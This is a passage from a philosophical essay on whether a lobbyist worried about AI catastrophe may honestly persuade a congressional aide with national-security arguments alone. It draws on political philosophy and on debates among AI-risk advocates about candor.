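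| **True but minor** | A week's delay | Some delay, of unknown length |
| **Weighed differently** | Six months, which she cares little about | Six months, which the aide cares a lot about |

If the claim is plainly false, the convergence reply fails. The aide is in the position of the modern-day Aristotle, and Dana knows that the public report would remove the aide's reason for supporting the bill. She can't fix this by putting the argument in conditional form. Rawls said that conjecture was meant to clear up misunderstandings, and here she would be relying on one. She should tell the aide about the report and see whether the aide has another reason to support the bill.

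Dana might object that the bill *is* justified to the aide, because AI could escape human control even though the aide hasn't realized it. Billingham considers a similar view from William Galston, who thinks we respect people by offering them what we take to be our "true and best reasons". Billingham finds this inadequate, because the other person may be unable to accept those reasons. Even if Galston is right, his view doesn't help Dana, because she left her true and best reason out of the meeting.

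The convergence reply does best in the disputed case. Dana expects no delay, but the evidence is mixed and the aide trusts experts who predict a one-year delay. Quong's principle would stop Dana from relying on that prediction because she thinks it is false. Billingham's would let her rely on it as long as a reasonable person who had heard her evidence could still believe the prediction. So she should mention her evidence, or at least be confident that the aide already knows about it. She also can't predict the delay herself, but she can say what would follow if the aide's experts were right.

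When a claim is unproven, Dana must not sound more confident than she is. A one-in-four chance of a 12-month delay gives an average delay of three months, which is more than the two the aide requires. She can present it as a chance and sincerely think that the aide has good enough reason to support the bill. If she thought the chance was one in ten, the average would be only 1.2 months, and telling the aide that the bill "will set them back a year" would win support that her real estimate doesn't justify. If she told the aide about her own fear, that people will lose control of AI, she would have to present that as a chance too.

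Billingham's weaker condition seems too lenient here. It requires only that an advocate not believe the bill is impossible to justify to the aide, so someone who has never looked into how likely the delay is would meet it. Dana has one listener and all morning to prepare, so she lacks the excuse of a citizen who would have to investigate the reasons of millions of strangers. Quong's original condition, that she reasonably believe the aide is justified in endorsing the bill, suits a lobbyist better.

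A true but minor claim is probably the hardest problem to notice, because Dana can mislead the aide without saying anything false. She says the bill would delay the weapons program, and the aide assumes she means long enough to matter. In an example from Billingham, Charlotte justifies interfering with Donald by citing something he values, although other things he values completely outweigh it in this case. Billingham thinks she shows Donald too little respect, because she picks out the considerations on her side and ignores the rest. Rawls similarly says that people exercising political power should sincerely believe the reasons they would offer are sufficient. Dana can avoid the problem by saying the delay would be about a week. The aide may then reject the bill, or may decide that a week's delay together with some other benefit is enough.

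### The same facts, weighed differently

In the last row of the table, Dana and the aide both expect a six-month delay. The aide thinks the delay is very valuable. Dana thinks it is worth something, but not much compared with lowering the chance that everyone dies.

This differs from the case of the week's delay. Dana regards the military benefit as minor in both cases, but by the aide's own standard a week is too short to matter and six months is not. The aide therefore has a good reason to support the bill, and Dana can sincerely offer it to him even though it wouldn't be enough to bring her to Washington.

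She doesn't need the convergence view to defend this. Quong distinguishes between people who share no relevant premises and people who share values but rank them differently. In the second case, he thinks any reasonable ranking can justify a law. Billingham finds this too permissive. In his example, Anthony and Belinda both care about equality and freedom of choice, and a law would increase equality but restrict choice. Belinda gives less weight to equality than Anthony does and rejects the law. Quong would allow it anyway, while Billingham says it isn't justified to her. The disagreement between Quong and Billingham doesn't affect the aide, whose own ranking of values supports the bill.

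Some apparent differences in how people weigh dangers are really disagreements about facts. Suppose Dana and the aide have the same values and agree that a catastrophe caused by AI would be 1,000 times as bad as a certain military setback. Dana thinks the chance of the catastrophe is one in ten, and the aide thinks it is one in 10,000. For Dana, the risk of catastrophe is 100 times as bad as the setback (1,000 × 1/10). For the aide, it is only a tenth as bad (1,000 × 1/10,000).

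That factual disagreement doesn't make Dana's military argument insincere, because she and the aide agree on the facts it relies on. But the philosophers who allow people to rely on different reasons mostly imagine them doing so openly. Billingham says supporters of the income for the unemployed can admit that their reasons differ and still support it sincerely. Sanders didn't let the students at Liberty University think he was an evangelical.

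## Where agreement ends and misrepresentation begins

Dana could have handled the meeting with the aide in several ways, some of them better than what she did and some much worse. Six versions run roughly from innocent to indefensible:

1. She says that China's developers shouldn't get the best chips, which she and the aide both believe, and gives no deeper reason.
2. She says the bill would hold back the Chinese military. She believes this, but it matters little to her.
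3. She says the military threat is reason enough to pass the bill, though she thinks it isn't.
4. The aide asks, "Why do you want this?" and she mentions only the military.
5. She makes a military argument that she thinks is false.
6. The aide asks whether she has some other reason, and she says no.

Four questions help to tell these apart.

| Version | Does she believe the reason? | Does she think it suffices? | Does the aide know she is leaving deeper reasons aside? | Would the aide act differently if told? |
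|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Shared reason** | Yes | Yes | Yes, more or less | Perhaps, but the aide can ask |
| **2. True but minor** | Yes | No, and she doesn't claim so | No | Perhaps |
| **3. "Reason enough"** | Yes | No, but she says so | No | Quite likely |
| **4. "Why do you want this?"** | Yes | Perhaps | No | Probably, since the aide asked |
| **5. False reason** | No | No | No | Yes, if the aide relied on it |
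| **6. Denial** | Yes | Perhaps | No, and she has said there are none | Probably, since the aide asked |

Dana can mislead the aide about the bill by giving a reason that she doesn't believe or thinks is insufficient. She can also mislead the aide about herself by leaving something out without the aide knowing.

### What her silence implies

In *Judicial Sincerity*, Schwartzman (2008) counts speakers as sincere if they believe what they say and mean to say it. Candor requires more, and he points out that lawyers use the word in two senses. They may mean that a judge gives enough information to avoid knowingly misleading people about a decision, or that the judge discloses everything he or she considers relevant.

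Suppose three judges agree on who should win an appeal. The judge writing the opinion thinks either of two legal reasons would be enough, but his colleagues reject the one he prefers, so he relies on the other and doesn't mention his preference. He is sincere, and his silence doesn't mislead anyone about why the court decided as it did. Schwartzman thinks that disclosing everything relevant would have gone beyond the judge's duty, and that nobody has grounds to complain, because the parties got a reason the judge believes is adequate.

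The first version of Dana's meeting is much like this. She makes a modest claim that she and the aide both believe, and the aide can tell that she must have some further reason for believing it.

Schwartzman's example of someone who is sincere but misleading is Saint Athanasius, who was rowing on a river when his persecutors came the other way and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he said, and rowed past them. When Dana spends half an hour talking about the Chinese military, she is closer to Athanasius than to the judge, since everything she says is true but leaves the aide with a false belief about her. She has less excuse than Athanasius, whose life was in danger, but unlike him she has not yet been asked a question.

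The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people convey things they don't say. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating with them and so will give as much information as the conversation needs. In his best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a job in philosophy, and says only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. The reader infers that the student is no good at philosophy, because otherwise the teacher would have said so. In the same way, the aide assumes that if Dana had a bigger reason for wanting the bill, she would have mentioned it.

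Leahy and Alfour claim in their post that hiding one's beliefs in predictably misleading ways is lying. One commenter drew on Grice to argue that this is too broad. The commenter takes iron supplements once a week and doesn't mention it in brief conversations, so people predictably assume the commenter doesn't take them. In the commenter's view, this isn't dishonest in any way that matters, because otherwise honest people would constantly have to volunteer trivial facts about themselves.

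The supplements are harmless because nobody would act differently if they knew. Dana's fear of losing control of AI is different, because the aide may later rely on her to judge an amendment. But a speaker doesn't always have to volunteer something just because it would change how the listener acts. If Dana were a Methodist and the aide disliked Methodists, she could keep quiet about it with a clear conscience, because her religion, unlike her fear of AI, has no bearing on the bill or on which amendments she will support.

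The philosopher Thomas Carson distinguishes withholding information from deception, but thinks withholding can amount to deception when the listener clearly expects the speaker to provide the information. Aides expect lobbyists to choose their arguments, but they probably also expect to hear whom a lobbyist represents and roughly what that group's purpose is. If Dana's business card says "Center for Preventing AI Catastrophe", she has more or less told the aide her motive and can spend the whole meeting on arguments about the army. Leaving out that motive would be much more misleading if she introduced herself as a China analyst.

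### When a reason is enough

Suppose Dana scores the bill's effects on one scale. She puts its cost at 10, its military benefit at 4 and its reduction of catastrophic risk at 20. Overall she thinks the bill is well worth passing:

4 + 20 − 10 = 14

If the bill did nothing about catastrophic risk, she would think it did more harm than good:

4 − 10 = −6

She may tell the aide that the bill helps against the military threat, because she thinks it does, but not that this threat alone justifies the bill. If she put the military benefit at 12, which exceeds the cost of 10, she could say both. Like the judge with two sufficient reasons, she could then rely on the one her listener accepts.

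People often claim that a reason is sufficient without using the word "sufficient." If Dana values the military benefit at 4, she can honestly say, "This would make things harder for the Chinese army," but not add, "That's why your boss has to vote for it." She can also say that anyone who values the military benefit at more than 10 should support the bill. That is true, and the aide may well be one of those people.

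Reasons can also justify a bill together. If Dana thinks the bill's benefit to people living under surveillance is worth 7 and its military benefit is worth 4, for a total of 11, she can say that the two together justify the bill, though neither does by itself.

Schwartzman's rule for judges is stricter. They must publish a reason that they believe is sufficient, and they may assert *only* such reasons. They can discuss weaker considerations, but not offer them as their own grounds. Without "only", a judge could hide one sincere reason among many insincere ones. This rule would be too strict for lobbyists, who may reasonably add up several small benefits. But lobbyists can also hide a sincere reason among insincere ones, for example in a handout with six bullet points when the author believes only one.

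The legal philosopher Martin Golding, whom Schwartzman quotes, thought a judge's sincerity was irrelevant to whether a decision is justified, because justification depends on how well the judge has reasoned. An aide might similarly say a military argument is good or bad no matter who makes it. Schwartzman replies that judges are more likely to give adequate reasons if they believe the reasons are adequate, and that nobody can criticize a decision's real grounds if the judge publishes different ones.

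Both replies apply to Dana. If she has studied the bill for a year and concluded that the military benefit doesn't cover the cost, her conclusion is useful evidence. By telling the aide the opposite, she withholds that evidence and replaces it with false evidence.

Dana owes the aide less than a judge owes the parties to a case. Schwartzman derives the judge's duty from the fact that the state will enforce the decision, and nobody has to obey Dana. But the ordinary duty not to deceive people still rules out Dana telling the aide that a reason suffices when she thinks it doesn't.

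The same problem comes up when people sign a joint statement or opinion. In a talk on judicial sincerity, Schwartzman describes how Justice Lewis Powell joined a tax opinion by Harry Blackmun that he thought was poor. Powell told a clerk that they didn't want to upset Blackmun, whose support he hoped for in an affirmative action case. Powell was insincere if he disagreed with Blackmun's reasoning, but if he thought it was adequate and would just have written something else himself, he was sincere but not candid.

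Coalitions on AI policy often send joint letters, so Dana may face Powell's choice. If she puts the benefit at 12, she can sign a letter that says the military threat justifies the bill. But if she puts it at 4 and signs to keep the hawks friendly, she is doing what Powell may have done.

### "Why do you want this?"

When the aide asks why Dana wants the bill, they are asking about her motive, and people normally answer that question with their main reason. So if she mentions only the Chinese army, the aide will assume that is her main reason. A man who moved to Chicago because of a divorce, and who also likes the lake, would mislead a friend in the same way by saying he moved for the lake.

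Dana hasn't exactly lied, because the army is one of her reasons. In the introduction to *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations*, which she edited with Sorin Baiasu, Sylvie Loriaux adopts the philosopher Sissela Bok's view that a lie is a statement the speaker thinks is false and wants others to believe. But Loriaux adds that people can be untruthful by exaggerating or concealing part of the truth to influence what others believe and do.

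The philosopher Jennifer Saul argues that misleading someone is generally no better than lying to them, other things being equal. If Saul is right, Dana earns no credit for choosing her words carefully. Keeping quiet is still different in practice, because the aide can then ask and find out, whereas an aide who has asked and been given a misleading answer has little reason to ask again.

Dana can avoid misleading the aide without describing the end of the world. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door looking for one's friend. But as Loriaux explains, he was assuming that the person being asked couldn't avoid answering yes or no. Dana can avoid it by saying, "We have several reasons, and I'd rather stick to the one that matters to your committee." The aide would then know that she was leaving something out and could decide whether to press her.

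One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post said that advocates aren't lying if they don't volunteer their fear of AI takeover, but that they are lying if someone asks them point-blank about the risk and they make it sound lower than they think it is. The commenter suspected that many people in AI policy would give such an answer, but admitted to having no specific evidence.

Another commenter gave an example from a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, how much risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, then listed measures that made sense either way, such as outside audits and tracking where large amounts of computing power go. The commenter thought this answer didn't reflect Matheny's real views, while someone else thought calling "I don't know" a lie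 was a bit of a stretch.

The accusation is based on a guess about what Matheny privately believed. He may have meant what he said, since nobody knew how large the risk was. Still, people who say "I don't know" when they have a rough estimate could easily add that the risk is high enough to worry them.

### False reasons and denials

If Dana tells the aide that a certain chip guides Chinese missiles when she thinks it doesn't, she is lying on any of these accounts. She could instead reason openly from conjecture.

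A false argument can do more damage than a false denial. Suppose the military benefit really is 12 and Dana truthfully says that it justifies the bill, but lies when the aide asks whether she has other reasons. She has wronged the aide, but the boss may still vote as the aide would have recommended with full information. If Dana instead persuades the aide with the false missile story, the boss may vote for a bill that does nothing the aide wanted.

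Dana's clearest misrepresentation of herself is still her denial. When the aide asks, "Is this about AI taking over the world?" she says, "No, it's just China." The aide has now asked directly about the belief that brought her to Washington, and she has denied holding it.

Dana may feel that one small lie hardly matters if it slightly lowers the chance that everyone dies. Loriaux notes that people who judge actions by their consequences can accept a lie that saves many lives, though they also worry about what frequent lying does to a society. But Dana's argument would justify almost any lie. If officials come to think that people who fear AI reason this way, they will have less reason to believe those people about anything, including the danger.

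Leahy and Alfour argue that people should be honest even when honesty seems to raise the chance of doom. They say that lies have more unintended consequences than people expect and encourage others to lie.

### Does her motive have to match her argument?

Some philosophers think advocates must do more than sincerely believe their argument is good. Robert Audi proposed two principles for citizens who want laws that restrict what other people may do. Under the principle of secular rationale, they shouldn't advocate such a law unless they have an adequate secular reason for it and are willing to offer it. The principle of secular motivation adds that such a reason must also be strong enough to move them by itself. Audi meant these as moral principles, not as legal limits on what citizens may say.

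Dana satisfies both principles, because her fear of AI has nothing to do with religion. But Audi also worried more generally that people come close to manipulation when they try to get others to do what they want by offering reasons that don't move them personally. A general version of his second principle would bar Dana from relying on the military argument unless it would be enough to move her.

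Critics reply that a law's justification depends on the quality of the reasons for it. Suppose a churchgoer wants shops to close on Sundays because the Bible commands rest. She has also read the evidence and sincerely believes that shop workers need a shared day off, and that this is enough to justify the law. But she would campaign for the law even if the evidence had pointed the other way. Under Audi's second principle, she should stay out of the campaign, although the workers' need for a day off doesn't depend on her motives.

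The critics also point out that people are often bad at knowing their own motives. If society expected everyone to disclose their motives, people with embarrassing motives would be tempted to invent better ones. People can also offer an argument that isn't their own reason for supporting a policy without manipulating anyone. For example, the churchgoer could say that her own reason is religious, and that she will drop her argument about workers if someone shows that it fails.

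The critics seem right. In the example where the military benefit is 12, Dana thinks that benefit justifies the bill. But if she stopped fearing AI, she would work on something else, because the bill would then be worth only slightly more than it costs. The general version of Audi's principle would therefore keep her from giving the aide an argument she believes is true and sufficient.

*Motive Matters* (Neblo 2014) argues that motives still matter in many cases. One example is Alabama's constitutional convention of 1901, which took the vote away from people convicted of certain crimes. The delegates said openly that their aim was white supremacy, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down in 1985, partly because of those statements. According to Neblo, the legislature soon debated similar measures but gave only respectable reasons, and the number of people who lost the vote grew. He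 can't prove that the old motives were still at work, but he thinks something is wrong with a political philosophy that gives people no basis for asking whether they were.

Neblo argues that Rawls's rules about public reasons are too weak to prevent this if speakers need only believe that somebody could reasonably give their argument significant weight. On almost any issue, people can find a respectable argument for what they already want. Somebody could probably defend almost any AI bill on security grounds. Dana could meet that standard while putting the military benefit at 4, because a reasonable hawk might put it at 12.

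Neblo proposes testing whether people would have made the same decision if they had relied only on acceptable arguments to which they were sincerely committed. If not, he says, the majority imposes its will on others through "polite lies". If the decision would have been the same, leaving out the majority's other reasons can be a form of respect.

For Dana, this gives the same result as asking whether her reason is sufficient. If she could consider only the military, she would oppose the bill at a military benefit of 4 and still favor it at 12. Neblo's question, whether Dana would still support the bill for the reason she gave, is therefore more useful to the aide than Audi's, which is whether that reason would have brought her to Washington.

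Neblo has some doubts about Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, but he accepts that democratic politics sometimes needs them. He asks that each member of the winning side be able to appeal sincerely to some set of acceptable reasons that is decisive for them, but the members don't have to share a reason. Dana can appeal to her fear of AI, and a hawk can appeal to worries about the Chinese army. The coalition therefore meets Neblo's standard, even if what Dana tells the aide does not.

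His examples mostly involve motives that people hide because they couldn't defend them in public, but Dana could defend hers. Her coalition is therefore less troubling than Alabama's legislature, though her silence is harder to excuse. Audi and Rawls give religious citizens a reason not to rest a law on their faith alone, but that reason doesn't justify leaving out Dana's claim about technology, which any citizen can examine.

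Neblo admits that motives are hard to detect and that accusing people of bad ones can poison a debate. Chrisman, in *Discursive Integrity and the Principles of Responsible Public Debate*, suggests paying attention to "discursive integrity", which is easier to observe. He defines it as a willingness to defend or modify what one says when others disagree, and distinguishes it from sincerity. Someone who answers every objection with "Well, it's just my opinion" may be sincere but lacks discursive integrity. Some philosophers have the opposite problem and will defend a claim indefinitely without making clear whether they believe it.

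Suppose the aide shows Dana that the chips in the bill have no military use. If she concedes the point and explains which reasons for the bill remain, the aide has good reason to trust her next argument. If she instead switches to trade without conceding, and then to surveillance when the trade argument fails, the aide may suspect that she never held her position for any of these reasons. She could clear this up by telling the aide her actual reasons.

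### Should advocates say what they fear?

People who work on AI risk have argued about this among themselves for years. Soares thinks many of them are worried about one danger but talk about another because it seems more palatable. One example he gives of what he calls cowardly statements, in the discussion under MIRI's post, is saying "we can all agree" it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make bioweapons, when the speaker thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger. His test is whether speakers have conveyed what they see as the core of the situation and how dire they think it is.

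That test requires a lot of candor, and Dana fails it even in the most innocent version of her meeting. Soares defends it mainly on practical grounds. He says that talking about lesser dangers takes time away from the main one, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and can make enemies of people who would have agreed about the main danger but dislike the milder proposals. An advocate who has talked only about bioweapons will also have less credibility a year later when he or she says that everyone may die.

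Soares's best evidence is the response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to MIRI, they approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements before it came out in 2025. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. So Dana may be wrong to assume that people who worry about armies won't listen to anything else.

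But seven is a small number, and endorsing a book is easier than voting for a bill. Most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none had been willing to do so publicly when Soares wrote, so they were about as open with their voters as Dana was with the aide.

Others in the movement think that leading with a shared reason is ordinary politics. The commenter who drew the line at point-blank questions had talked to a number of people in AI policy jobs. The commenter thought that most of those who cited bioweapons as a reason for a policy did believe in that danger, but guessed that they worried more about an AI takeover. They had chosen the argument that was easier to defend. The commenter said it is normal in politics to leave out many of one's beliefs.

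Another commenter compared them to campaigners for partial cuts in nuclear weapons, who don't have to add that world peace would be better still. The commenter conceded that there is probably less common knowledge in the case of AI. This matters because everyone knows that disarmament campaigners would like world peace, so they mislead nobody by not mentioning it, whereas the aide doesn't know what Dana is afraid of.

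The people Leahy and Alfour criticized may also have been hiding less than the two writers supposed. This commenter's admittedly rough estimates of the chance of doom were 35% as things stood, 25% if the government ordered a pause in building larger models, 5% with a good regulator, and 3% with a full international halt lasting at least ten years. Someone with these estimates can campaign for a regulator without concealing much, because they think it would achieve most of what a halt would.

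Part of Leahy and Alfour's reply is that each person who keeps quiet out of tact makes it harder for the next to speak. They want a norm of publicly stating one's true beliefs about serious matters, and they accept that those who follow it will suffer at first.

The commenter who defended omission as normal was uneasy about its effects for a similar reason. Advisers who thought superintelligence could transform the world by 2028 were talking to government officials who might be able to act, but weren't telling them this. The commenter also said that established advocates want newcomers to be careful about what they say, because if amateurs pitch a policy badly, congressional staff may laugh it off and then dismiss the same policy when an established group proposes it six months later. The commenter guessed that this pressure discourages talk that sounds like science fiction.

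On the other hand, the people in question had much more experience of government than the commenter, and they may be right that frankness would discredit them. The commenter had heard secondhand of one person in Washington who lost standing after admitting a serious fear of AI takeover.

Soares thought SB 1047, a California bill, should have been bolder. A commenter called Buck thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and couldn't see which opponents it would have won over. Soares replied that, as far as he remembered, he too had expected a bolder bill to be less likely to pass. He had wanted one anyway, for its effect on the public conversation and because it would have done more if it had passed. So they disagree partly about whether an advocate's first job is to pass the bill or to change what people think.

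Candor also doesn't always require bold statements. One participant in the same discussion said that people who put the risk closer to 25% can't honestly announce that AI development "should stop" without saying how, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. The participant compared them to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime, only for another regime to replace it. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe but tells an aide that everyone is going to die misrepresents their beliefs, as Dana did, but in the opposite direction.

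An organizer at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, used to think that people who joined over other issues would come to care about the risk of extinction, like people who become vegan for the environment and later come to care about animals. But when the leaders of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The organizer now wants the group to emphasize extinction in everything it does, including its protests about other issues.

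This is one organizer's account of a few campaigns. It may apply more to movements than to lobbying, because PauseAI needed the artists to keep turning up, while Dana needs the aide to recommend one vote.
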